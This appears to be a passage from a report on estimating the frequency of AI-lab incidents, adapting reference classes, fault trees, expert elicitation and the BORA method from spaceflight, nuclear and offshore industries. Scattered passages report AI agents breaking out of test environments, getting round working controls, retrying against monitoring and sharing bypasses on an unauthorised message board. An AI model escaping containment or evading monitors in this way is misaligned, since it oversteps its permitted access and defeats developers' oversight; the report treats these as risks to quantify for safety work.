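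*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which covers methods from several safety-critical industries, finds that public estimates of AI risk mostly measure model capabilities. Capability is an input to an estimate of incident frequency but cannot replace that estimate. An analyst with almost no incidents to count may therefore look to industries with longer records. Some people object that AI has no valid reference class, meaning no population similar enough to borrow a frequency from, but the analyst can at least state how each candidate differs from AI.

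The analyst should list several candidate populations before looking at their rates, because it is tempting to choose the one with the most convenient rate. The analyst should then compare each population with AI development on the task people do, the exposure, how reliably failures are discovered, and how mature the technology is.

| Population | Task | Exposure | Detection | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
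| Laboratory-acquired infections | Staff keep something dangerous inside a closed space | Hours or procedures, which few laboratories publish | Workers may not connect an illness with the laboratory | Decades of settled practice |
| Computer-security breaches | Companies keep attackers out, whereas an AI developer must also keep its own systems in | Company-years | Often late; victims may stay silent | Attacks and defences keep changing |
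| Early spaceflight | Engineers operate a powerful machine near the limits of experience | Launches, which are easy to count | Most failures are obvious | New designs fail more in early flights |
| Nuclear plants | Operators rely on several barriers in series | Reactor-years | Operators report serious events to a regulator | Designs stay in service for decades |

Laboratory work is the closest match to the task of running an AI evaluation, because a small mistake by staff can let something out of containment. But laboratory infection rates are unreliable, since infections go unnoticed and the number of people or procedures at risk is often unknown. Rocket launches have excellent counts but much less in common with an AI evaluation. The analyst will often find that the most similar populations have poor data, and should keep both these and the less similar, better-counted ones on the list.

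In spaceflight, a rocket's failure rate depends on how mature its design is. Feynman reports that the range safety officer, Louis Ullian, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 24. That count includes the first few flights of new designs, when engineers were still finding errors. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets.

The Shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so this is equivalent to 16 failures in 500 missions, or 1 in 31. But 13 of the 16 came in the first half of that time, so the rate fell from 1 in 19 in the first half to 1 in 83 in the second. Which rate to use for AI developers depends on whether they have also passed an early phase with more failures. They do fix faults, but they also replace their systems every few months,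 so an analyst can't assume that they have.

A borrowed rate also needs a unit of exposure that exists at an AI developer. If a launch corresponds to a major model release and the developer has four releases a year, the rocket rate of 1 in 24 becomes 0.17 incidents a year. If a launch corresponds to setting up a test environment and the developer sets up 300 a year, the same rate gives 12.5 incidents a year. This choice changes the answer 75-fold, far more than the choice between new and mature rockets, so the analyst should explain it. Releases are the better match here because launches and releases are both rare events that follow months of preparation, but the match is still loose.

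### Keeping the spread

Suppose the analyst keeps two candidates, the rocket rate of 0.17 a year and the nuclear insurers' old estimate of one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. If a developer-year is equivalent to a reactor-year, which is another assumption, the nuclear figure is 0.0025 a year. The candidates differ by a factor of 67.

The ordinary average of the rocket and nuclear rates is 0.085, about half the rocket rate, because the nuclear rate is too small to affect it much. The geometric average, the square root of their product, is 0.020. An analyst who reports only one of these averages hides the fourfold difference between them and the 67-fold difference between the original rates. It is more honest to give the range from 0.0025 to 0.17 and say which population each end comes from. If the insurer needs one number, the analyst should state the weights. With an 80% weight on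 rockets and 20% on reactors, for example, the average is 0.13.

The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix to a review of NASA after the Challenger accident, describes a fuller way to express the same uncertainty. The analyst uses test data, experience with similar equipment and expert judgement to draw a curve over the possible frequencies. The curve is wider when more is unknown. It is drawn on a logarithmic scale, which suits borrowed rates because a tenfold disagreement has the same width anywhere on the scale.

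The curve should usually be wider than the spread between the candidates, because they may all be wrong in the same direction. For example, Anthropic alone has disclosed four break-ins by AI systems that happened in 2026. At 0.17 a year, the chance of four or more in a year is about 3 in 100,000. Three of the four shared a cause, but even if those three count as one incident, the chance of two or more is about 1%. The borrowed range is therefore too low for break-ins, and an analyst should start from the developers' own records. For rarer events, such as a hospital shutdown, there may be no such record to correct the range.

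### The Shuttle as a test of early estimates

Early estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk can be compared with its completed record. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle*, the fleet flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. Two ended in fatal accidents, in 1986 and 2003, according to The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World’s First Reusable Spacecraft*.

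At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, NASA should have expected 1.35 losses in 135 flights, with a 39% chance of two or more. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more was about one in a million. The two actual losses fit the engineers' figure, and the managers' figure was too low by a factor of roughly 1,500. But two losses are too few to confirm the engineers' figure, because they are compatible with any rate from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

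The managers could not have got their figure from the flight record. By the rule of three, a 95% upper bound of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 flights without a loss, and the Shuttle had completed 24 before Challenger's last launch. Those 24 flights give an upper bound of 1 in 8 by the rule of three and a Jeffreys estimate of 1 in 48. The Jeffreys estimate implies 2.3 losses over the remaining 111 flights, and there were two. The match is partly luck, since one or four losses would have been unsurprising, but this crude formula, which uses no engineering knowledge, was still far more accurate than the managers' figure.

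The borrowed rate for solid-fuel rockets also did reasonably well. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so 135 flights used 270 of them. Ullian's raw rate implies about 11 failures, and the rate for mature rockets implies 5.4. Feynman thought that special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, which implies fewer than 2.7. One booster caused a loss, Challenger's. (The 2003 accident began with foam from the fuel tank.) The raw rate thus gave about 11 times as many failures as occurred, and each correction brought the estimate closer. However, NASA redesigned the booster joints after 1986, so most of the flights used a better booster than the one Feynman was assessing.

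NASA had rejected this comparison because the earlier rockets were unmanned. Its officials argued that, because the Shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether that meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. He also pointed out that NASA was appealing to history while refusing to count the failures in it. An AI developer may have good reasons to reject a borrowed rate, but it should name the difference and estimate its effect, as Feynman did for early design errors. Terrible consequences are a reason to take care, but they justify a lower rate only if that care prevents incidents.

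The Shuttle programme alone can't establish that outsiders' rates are generally more accurate than insiders' estimates. People still discuss the 1 in 100,000 figure because two Shuttles were lost, and optimistic estimates that turned out well get less attention. Nuclear power is a second example, since the insurers' estimate proved closer than the government's much lower one.

The Shuttle's risk also changed over time, which its overall average doesn't show. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), a NASA calculation, used 30 years of experience to reassess earlier flights and found that the risk moved in steps instead of falling smoothly. It sometimes rose, for instance when NASA gave up safety margin for performance. An AI developer that shortens its testing to release a model sooner may be making a similar trade, and a starting frequency taken from its years with fewer incidents would then be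 too low.

### Pooling across developers

Other AI developers are a closer comparison than rockets or reactors. Pooling uses their records without assuming that every developer has the same frequency. Each developer's estimate is an average of its own rate and the group's:

estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × group rate

w = V ÷ (V + m/T)

Here m is the group rate, T is the developer's exposure and V is the variance of the true frequencies across developers. The term m/T is the variance that chance alone would produce in one developer's observed rate. The weight w is close to 0 if most of the variation looks like chance, but if developers differ greatly or each has a long record, w is close to 1 and the estimate stays close to the developer's own rate.

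Suppose six developers have had 4, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 incidents in a year (invented figures). The group rate is 1 a year. The variance of the six counts is 2.4, and chance accounts for about 1 of that, which leaves V = 1.4. The weight w is 1.4 ÷ 2.4, or 0.58. The estimate for the developer with four incidents falls to 2.75, because a very high count is probably due partly to bad luck. The three developers with none rise to 0.42 each, and the two with one incident stay at 1.

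Atwood (2014) discusses methods of this kind for equipment that has never failed. They often give more accurate results than a noninformative prior such as Jeffreys's. But there are only about six large AI developers, whereas a plant may have hundreds of similar valves.

With so few, V is little more than a guess. Suppose that three of the first developer's four incidents came from one faulty set-up and the analyst counts them as one. The counts are now 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The group rate and the variance of the counts are both 0.67, so chance can explain all of the variance. V and w are therefore zero, and every developer gets the same estimate of 0.67. The change in counting alone has cut the first developer's estimate from 2.75 to 0.67.

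Pooling also assumes that, before seeing the counts, the analyst had no reason to expect more incidents at one developer than another. This is doubtful if one runs thousands of cyber evaluations and another runs a few dozen. Using incidents per run removes some of this difference, but it doesn't correct for differences in detection. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records, and a developer that has never searched will have a lower count for that reason alone. Pooling would then pull Anthropic's estimate down towards these undercounted rates.

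An analyst with six developers should therefore calculate the estimates for several values of w and show the results together. For the developer with four separate incidents, the estimate ranges from 1 incident a year if w is 0 to 4 a year if w is 1.

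## Starting frequencies from work steps and expert judgement

An analyst can estimate the frequency of an incident that has no statistics by splitting it into steps, estimating each step and multiplying the estimates. For example, a developer may never have had a break-in caused by an open internet connection, but its staff set up test environments all year, so someone can count the set-ups and find out how many went wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, the first to apply it on a large scale.

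### From a mistake to an incident

The chain begins with an initiating error, such as leaving a live internet connection in an environment that should be closed, and continues through the barriers that might catch it. Suppose a developer has two: a colleague checks each environment before use, and a monitoring system watches the agent during the run. All the figures for this developer are invented:

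250 set-ups a year × 0.01 chance of a live connection × 0.4 chance that the check misses it × 0.25 chance that monitoring does not stop the agent = 0.25 incidents a year

The staff make 2.5 errors a year, and the check misses one of them. One environment a year therefore goes into use with a live connection, and in a quarter of such cases monitoring fails to stop the agent. This gives one incident every four years on average, or a 22% chance of at least one next year.

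The 0.4 is the chance that the checker misses a live connection when there is one. A checker who correctly passes thousands of closed environments could still miss 40% of the open ones.

The calculation also assumes that an agent with a live connection always breaks into something unless monitoring stops it. That is pessimistic for an environment that hosts only a few runs. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, 8.2% of runs involved unsanctioned actions online. At that rate, if runs were independent, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action would be 57% in ten runs and 99% in fifty. An analyst with records of how agents behave online should add the chance that an agent attempts a break-in as a separate factor.

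A fault tree is a diagram of the same calculation, drawn downwards from the incident to its causes. Where several things must all happen, they meet at an AND gate and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Where any one of them is enough, they meet at an OR gate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use both gates in a method they developed at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. For two independent causes A and B, the OR gate is

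P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

Suppose the connection can be live because staff set a firewall rule wrongly (0.006) or because a contractor supplied an open environment (0.004). The formula gives 0.009976, almost the same as the sum of the two. The 0.01 above might arise this way.

The result covers only incidents that start with a faulty set-up. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got round controls that were working, and incidents of that kind would need their own branch of the tree. If the analyst put that branch at 0.1 incidents a year (also an invented figure), the total would be 0.35. A path that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total, however likely it is. Jackson and colleagues report from a workshop with 22 experts that many current AI risk models may in effect give lower bounds for this reason.

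### Where each number could come from

| Part of the calculation | Invented value | Evidence from the developer | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-ups a year | 250 | Records of environments created | Next year's test plans |
| Live connection by mistake | 0.01 | Automatic tests of every new environment | Human-error probabilities from nuclear practice |
| Check misses it | 0.4 | Planting known faults and counting those the checker finds | Human-error probabilities, or expert judgement |
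| Monitoring does not stop the agent | 0.25 | Drills in which an agent tries to get out | Expert judgement |

Evidence from the developer is better, but small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If the developer planted 20 faults and the checker missed 8, the estimated chance of missing a fault would be 0.4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.19 to 0.64.

Nuclear analysts have published generic probabilities for human errors. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005) gives starting values of 0.001 for an error in carrying out an action and 0.01 for an error in diagnosing a situation. If a set-up has ten actions and an error in any one of them would leave the connection live, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 0.01. The published probabilities are for ordinary conditions, and the analyst multiplies them later if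 staff are rushed or poorly trained.

Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983) describes an older and more detailed method, known as THERP. For a person who checks routine work using written material, it gives a 0.1 chance of missing an error, with a range from 0.02 to 0.5. It also has formulas for cases where one failure makes the next more likely. If the checker would miss an error with probability N when working independently, the chance becomes

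(1 + 6N)/7 for moderate dependence

(1 + N)/2 for high dependence

With N = 0.1, these give 0.23 and 0.55, so 0.4 would suit a checker who relies quite heavily on what the first person told them. At Anthropic, for example, internet access was open because of a misunderstanding with its contractor. A checker who shared that misunderstanding would have had little reason to test the connection.

Swain and Guttmann wrote for nuclear plants, where trained operators follow written procedures on equipment that changes slowly. Nobody has shown that staff who configure AI test environments make errors at similar rates, so using the nuclear figures for them assumes that they do. The figures still give the developer a number to check against its own logs.

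### When one cause defeats several barriers

Multiplying average failure rates can give too low an answer if the same conditions weaken every barrier. Suppose half of the 250 set-ups happen in rushed weeks and half in calm ones:

| | Live connection | Check misses it | Monitoring fails | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed weeks, 125 set-ups | 0.015 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Calm weeks, 125 set-ups | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
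| Simple averages, 250 set-ups | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The true total is 0.46 a year, nearly twice what the averages imply, because most errors happen in the weeks when the barriers are weakest. The analyst can avoid this underestimate by measuring each step only on the cases that reach it. Three-quarters of the live connections occur in rushed weeks, so the check misses 50% of them, not 40%. Monitoring then fails in 37% of the cases that get past the check. Multiplying 250 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.37 gives 0.46.

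Jackson and colleagues warn that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Modelling the dependence is laborious because ten parameters have 45 pairs that might be related, which is a good reason to use a short chain like this one.

Murray and colleagues found that smaller steps are easier to estimate and show where a safeguard would help most. But an expert who estimates a whole step can allow for paths that nobody has listed, and splitting the step leaves those paths out. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting once an expert can estimate the step. It also helps to ask the experts directly for the total frequency, because an answer five times the calculated one may mean they know of a path that is missing from the tree.

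### An agent that looks for a way out

Fault trees were designed for hazards such as pressurised gas, which escapes if a valve fails. An AI agent may also search for faulty safeguards. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that AI systems can find failure paths missing from the analyst's diagram, and that the chance of failure changes as developers modify the systems.

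Repeated attempts alone can raise the estimate substantially. Suppose the 0.25 is the chance that monitoring fails to stop one attempt, and blocking an attempt does not end the run. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75^4, or 68%, after four attempts and 94% after ten. The invented developer's frequency would rise from 0.25 to 0.68 or 0.94 incidents a year. The analyst should therefore define the 0.25 as the chance of failure over the whole use of an environment, including retries, and estimate it from drills in which the agent may try again.

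Agents can also share what they learn, as OpenAI's did on their unauthorised message board. Once one agent finds a way past a barrier, others can use it, so a thousand agents' attempts to pass it aren't independent.

Security analysts already model adversaries who look for weaknesses and intend to cause harm, which Touzet and colleagues call threat modelling. An agent trying to pass a test may not intend harm, but its search for a way past a barrier has much the same effect on the barrier's failure rate. The fault tree is still useful for calculating how often an agent gets an opportunity. The chance that the agent takes it has to come from tests of the current model, which the developer should repeat with each new model.

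### Asking experts for numbers

When the developer has no logs or drills for a step, the analyst can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for asking people who know the work. To capture each expert's uncertainty, the analyst asks for quantiles instead of a single best guess. These are usually the values that the expert thinks the true figure has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. For the monitoring step, an expert might answer 0.1, 0.25 and 0.6.

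The experts answer separately before any discussion, so that the first or most senior speaker doesn't pull everyone towards one number. They then compare reasons and answer again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the main features of such procedures, including repeated rounds and anonymous feedback, to the Delphi method of the 1960s. SaferAI uses a variant called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the limits. Discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings, and the experts do not have to agree.

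The analyst can combine the experts' answers by averaging their probability distributions with equal weights. SaferAI does this with a simulation that picks one expert at random, draws a value for every step from that expert's distributions, calculates the result, and repeats the process many times. Using one expert's values for the whole chain preserves the tendency of experts who are pessimistic about one step to be pessimistic about the others.

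The ranges also show how uncertain the final frequency is. Suppose the experts' middle values are the ones in the invented case, and their 90% ranges run from a third to three times the 0.01, and from half to double the other two probabilities. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the frequency has a 90% range of roughly 0.06 to 1.1 incidents a year. On a logarithmic scale, the width of this range is the square root of the sum of the three squared widths. Setting every estimate to the bottom or top of its range would give 0.02 to 3, which is too wide because all three are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction.

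The average of this distribution is about 0.37, not 0.25, because the high values raise it. The analyst therefore needs to know whether the experts' best guesses were averages, medians or most likely values. Multiplying the guesses gives the average result only if they are averages and their errors are independent.

More than half of the uncertainty in this example comes from the 0.01 figure, so testing every new environment for a live connection would improve the estimate more than another round of questions about monitoring.

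### Giving more weight to experts with better records

Some experts judge their own uncertainty better than others do. The statistician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which weights experts by their responses to seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers but the experts don't. At an AI developer, a seed question might be how many of last year's environments failed an automatic test.

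If an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for 20 seed questions, about 1 true answer should fall below the lowest value, 9 in each of the two middle intervals, and 1 above the highest value. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, let s be the share of true answers in each interval and p the share expected. The analyst finds

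2 × number of questions × sum of s × ln(s/p)

and looks up the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds it.

Suppose expert A's counts are 1, 10, 8 and 1. The statistic is 0.22 and the calibration score is 0.97. Expert B is overconfident, with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, so the statistic is 12.4 and the calibration score is 0.006. Cooke weights each expert by the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if B's information score is twice A's, B gets about 1% of the total weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

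Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, compared Cooke's performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. The performance weights did better in 32 of them when tested on the same seed questions used to set the weights. That test is easy to pass, so they also set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good.

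But they measured success by multiplying calibration and information. In the harder test, the performance-weighted answers had only about 75% of the calibration of the equally weighted ones, but won because their ranges were much more informative. An insurer that needs to know how bad a year could be may reasonably prefer the wider, better-calibrated answer. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, found no reliable advantage for performance weights in an earlier test on held-out questions. With only a few seed questions, equal weights are the safer default, though the seed questions are worth asking because they reveal experts whose ranges are far too narrow.

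### What SaferAI's experts said

SaferAI has used expert elicitation to study cyberattacks by people using AI. Its numbers show how much experts disagree about comparable steps, although they are not incident rates for developers.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to succeed in making malware with the help of an AI model. The researchers told them that the chance without AI was 25%. The experts gave an estimate for each of five computer-security puzzles, assuming each time that it was the hardest one the model could reliably solve. The researchers invited twenty specialists from universities, think tanks, research labs and government. Seven gave estimates for every puzzle, and the researchers removed answers from two people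 who had misread the question.

The experts split into two groups for the discussions. Five answers survive for the fourth puzzle:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A thought that many criminals lack skill and would benefit greatly from such a model. Group B thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about the messy work of making real malware. If the analyst had convened only one group, its members' agreement would have looked like strong evidence. Five people are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result is a good reason to run two groups and keep everyone's first answers.

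The experts also asked how strong the victim's defences were and how much time the criminals had. An analyst asking about the monitoring step would need to specify the model, its tools, the length of the run and who responds to alerts.

SaferAI then built nine larger models of cyberattacks, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025). Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached took part. They estimated one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, and each gave about 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the team used estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

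The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their answers for total damage were so skewed that the average lay above the 75th percentile. They also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Experts should usually give a wider range when they are further from the group's view, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it.

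On the scenario that both estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and the human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. Neither set of estimates has been checked against actual attacks, so it isn't known which is more accurate. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

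This suggests estimating a developer's incident frequency by counting quantities such as the 250 set-ups and asking experts only for the probabilities. But when a probability is small, experts' answers can look close and still give very different frequencies. Answers of 0.001 and 0.01 differ by less than one percentage point, but the second makes the invented developer's frequency ten times higher.

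SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would notice wrong numbers. The team secretly altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one reviewer, in a field with many past attacks to compare against. An expert asked about AI agents escaping from test environments has far fewer past cases to draw on.

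### Bands instead of exact numbers

The method of Wisakanto and colleagues, called "PRA for AI" after probabilistic risk assessment, requires less precision. They have turned it into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. The assessor works through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and traces how each could lead to harm. They then place the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands and record their reasons and assumptions. The workbook combines the results in a report card. Like SaferAI's estimates, these depend on who makes the judgements.

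With tenfold bands, the invented developer's estimate of 0.25 incidents a year would fall in the band from 0.1 to 1. The band reflects what the analyst knows more accurately than 0.25 alone, although the 90% range of 0.06 to 1.1 extends slightly beyond it at both ends. Bands work less well for the individual steps. If the analyst knows each of three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, their highest possible product is 1,000 times the lowest. A band also hides any improvement within it, such as a cut from 0.8 to 0.2 incidents a year.

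### If experts underestimate AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert in its surveys is substantially underestimating AI progress.

This matters for the steps that depend on what an agent can do. If experts judged monitoring against a weaker agent than the one the developer will run next year, their estimate of 0.25 may be too low. Raising it to 0.5 would double the invented developer's incident frequency to 0.5 a year.

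The institute compared forecasts with benchmark results, not with incidents, so its finding doesn't show that every incident forecast is too low, or how large any error is. Faster AI progress doesn't make staff more likely to leave a connection open, and better AI could also improve the monitoring. A person who misjudges the pace of research may still know how often a colleague's check fails.

SaferAI partly avoids this problem by asking experts to estimate what would happen if a model could solve a stated task, so they don't have to predict when such a model will exist. An analyst can likewise ask experts how often monitoring would fail against today's agent and against one that can work unaided for four times as long. If progress is faster than expected, the analyst can switch to the estimate for the stronger agent without asking the experts again.

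## Adjusting a starting frequency for the organisation

The invented developer's starting frequency of 0.25 incidents a year applies to ordinary working conditions. If its staff are rushed or skip required checks, the analyst should expect more incidents. To estimate how many more, the analyst scores the organisation on factors such as time pressure and converts the scores into an adjustment multiplier, the number by which they multiply a starting frequency or probability.

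*Organizational Factors in Reliability Models* (Paté-Cornell, 1991) proposed an early way to connect management with accidents, using an example from work for NASA. The analyst estimates how likely people are to make an error in a component, how likely quality control is to find it, and how much an uncorrected error weakens the system. These estimates depend partly on whether information degrades as it passes through the organisation and whether people cut corners when objectives conflict.

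*On the Theoretical Foundations and Principles of Organizational Safety Risk Analysis* (Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi, 2007) reviews several later models. MACHINE (1992), which analysts have used on British railway accidents, traces errors to conditions such as poor training, and traces those conditions to company policy. WPAM (1994), for nuclear plants, follows organisational weaknesses through the plant's main work processes. SAM (1996), which Paté-Cornell helped to develop, connects management to accidents through the decisions of individual staff. The omega factor (1999) is the number of failures the organisation adds divided by the number that would happen anyway, so an omega of 0.5 means that the organisation has raised a component's failure rate by half. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi found that none of the existing models adequately explained how to measure its factors.

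BORA (Barrier and Operational Risk Analysis), the Norwegian method for estimating oil and gas leaks, is easier to copy because Haugen and colleagues published its formulas and weights. The research project began in 2003, and the team tried the method in case studies with oil companies before publishing it in full in 2007.

### From scores to a multiplier

BORA adjusts each event in the fault tree separately. For each event, the team picks the factors that influence it from a list of 30 covering the staff, the task, the equipment, the paperwork and the organisation. Events have between one and eleven factors each.

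Experts then weight the factors in a workshop. Each expert first judges alone how much the chance of the event would change if a factor went from the best standard in the industry to the worst. The group then discusses the answers and agrees on 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 points for each factor. A factor's weight is its points divided by the total for all factors, so the weights sum to 1.

Next, the team scores the state of each factor at the particular installation. A is the best standard in the industry, C is the average and F is the worst practice. To turn these letters into numbers, experts choose the lowest and highest values that the event's probability could plausibly take, P_low and P_high. If P_ave is the industry average, then

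Q(A) = P_low/P_ave

Q(C) = 1

Q(F) = P_high/P_ave

B lies halfway between A and C, while D and E lie one-third and two-thirds of the way from C to F. The revised probability is

P_revised = P_ave × sum of (weight × Q)

and the sum is the adjustment multiplier.

Haugen and colleagues give weights for an independent check that the job required but nobody performed. The scores below are invented, and the range runs from 0.2 to 5 times the average:

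| Factor | Points | Weight | Score | Q | Weight × Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work practice | 10 | 0.45 | C | 1 | 0.45 |
| Supervision | 6 | 0.27 | C | 1 | 0.27 |
| Communication | 4 | 0.18 | D | 2.33 | 0.42 |
| Time pressure | 2 | 0.09 | F | 5 | 0.45 |
| Total | 22 | 1 | | | 1.6 |

(The columns do not add exactly because of rounding.) If people normally skip the check on 1% of jobs, they would skip it on 1.6% here. Time pressure has the worst possible score, but on its own it would raise the probability by only 36%, because the experts gave it the smallest weight. Work practice, which covers whether staff follow procedures or accept shortcuts, would multiply the probability by 2.8 if it alone scored F.

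The calculation requires a starting probability for an organisation that would score C on everything. Generic human-error probabilities roughly meet this requirement, but a figure from the developer's own logs does not. If 1% of the developer's environments went wrong while its staff were under severe time pressure, the 1% already includes the effect of that pressure, and multiplying it by a time-pressure factor would count the effect twice. An analyst who starts from the developer's own figure should adjust only for what has changed since the developer collected the data.

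One BORA case study compared four sources for the scores: a staff survey, audits of technical safety, meetings with two or three operations staff, and accident investigations. For the audits, the team rated each finding's relevance to an event as 9, 4 or 1 and used these ratings as weights to average the Q values. For example, a highly relevant finding (9) with a Q of 2.5 and a slightly relevant one (1) with a Q of 0.1 average 2.26. If the findings covered only part of what mattered, the team assumed that the rest was average, which moves the multiplier towards 1. Haugen and colleagues found the audits the most useful source and the staff meetings a good supplement, although people may score their own workplace too generously.

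### How the chosen range limits the result

Since the weights sum to 1, the multiplier is a weighted average of the Q values. It can never go above P_high/P_ave or below P_low/P_ave, however bad or good the organisation is. The experts' choice of range also affects every result in between. Haugen and colleagues tabulate four ranges, which give these multipliers for the scores above:

| Range, relative to average | Q for D | Q for F | Multiplier |
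|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 0.33 to 3 | 1.67 | 3 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 to 5 | 2.33 | 5 | 1.61 |
| 0.1 to 10 | 4 | 10 | 2.36 |

The same organisation with the same scores is therefore 15% or 136% worse than average, depending on a range the experts chose by judgement. An analyst who reports a multiplier of 1.6 should also report the range, and preferably the results for a narrower and a wider range.

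The published conversion is not entirely settled. For the widest range, the formula gives 4 for D and 7 for E, but the case-study team used 2.5 and 5.5. Using the team's value for D lowers the last multiplier in the table from 2.36 to 2.09.

The limit applies to each event, not to the whole chain. With a range up to 5, the invented developer's 0.01 chance of a live connection could rise to 0.05. The chances that the check and the monitoring fail could rise only to 1, the maximum for a probability. If every factor scored F at every step, the developer would have 250 × 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 12.5 incidents a year, 50 times the starting frequency. Modest multipliers also compound, so three steps at 1.6 each raise the frequency about fourfold.

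### Where the weights are fragile

Adding a factor reduces the influence of all the others. If the workshop had also given documentation 6 points and the installation had scored C on it, the multiplier in the worked example would have dropped from 1.61 to 1.48. The factors with bad scores would have a smaller share of the total weight, even though the organisation was no better run. A team that lists every factor it can think of will tend to get multipliers close to 1.

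The weights also differ between workshops. The example above comes from a case study of jobs in which workers seal off equipment before working on it. Another case study looked at valves that staff leave in the wrong position. Both covered the same kind of event, a required check that nobody performed, but experts gave time pressure a weight of 0.09 in the first study and 0.38 in the second. With a range up to 5, an F for time pressure multiplies the probability by 1.36 in the first and by 2.5 in the second. The jobs are different, so both weights could be right, but it is hard to see why a rush would make people so much more likely to skip one check than the other.

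Haugen and colleagues intended to recommend default weights for analysts who could not hold a workshop, but they published none because they did not get access to enough installations. An AI developer could use the offshore weights to start discussion among its own experts, but would have no good reason to adopt them unchanged.

*Modeling safety barriers and risk analysis in cement firing systems* (Taibi, Hamaidi and colleagues, 2025) applies BORA to spills of hot material in cement plants. The researchers inspected a plant and interviewed operators to find the events that could start a spill, then scored and weighted the factors affecting the safety barriers. Their work shows that people can adapt the method to another industry, but being able to complete the calculation is not evidence that the multipliers are right.

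### The valve example

Haugen and colleagues work through the whole calculation for a leak from a valve that someone leaves in the wrong position after maintenance. Staff carry out 28 flowline inspections a year, with a 0.003 chance of a wrong valve each time. The technician is then supposed to check the work with a checklist. The chance that the technician skips this self-check is 0.01, and the chance that a completed self-check misses the valve is 0.33. Under average conditions this gives

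28 × 0.003 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.33) = 0.0283 leaks a year

or one every 35 years. The 0.99 is there because a self-check can miss the valve only if the technician does it.

In the example, time pressure, work practice and the human-machine interface (such as valve labels and position indicators) score D. Everything else scores C. The leak frequency rises to 0.0842 a year, almost three times the average. Haugen and colleagues do not state the ranges behind this figure, but it follows if P_high is ten times the average for the two small probabilities and 1 for the largest:

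| Event | Average probability | Combined weight of the D factors | Multiplier | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve in wrong position | 0.003 | 0.43 | 2.29 | 0.00686 |
| Self-check skipped | 0.01 | 0.77 | 3.31 | 0.0331 |
| Self-check misses the valve | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.27 | 0.419 |

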